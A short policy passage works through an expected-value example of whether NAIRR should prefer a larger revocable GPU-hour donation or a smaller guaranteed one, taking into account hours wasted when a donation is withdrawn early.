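Stricter terms might make some companies give less. Suppose a company offers either a million GPU-hours that it could withdraw without notice or 800,000 that it guarantees not to withdraw early. If there is a 30% chance that it would end the first offer halfway through, NAIRR can expect 850,000 hours from it. But if half of the hours used before a withdrawal were wasted on work that couldn't be finished, the expected number of useful hours would fall to 775,000, and the smaller donation would be better.
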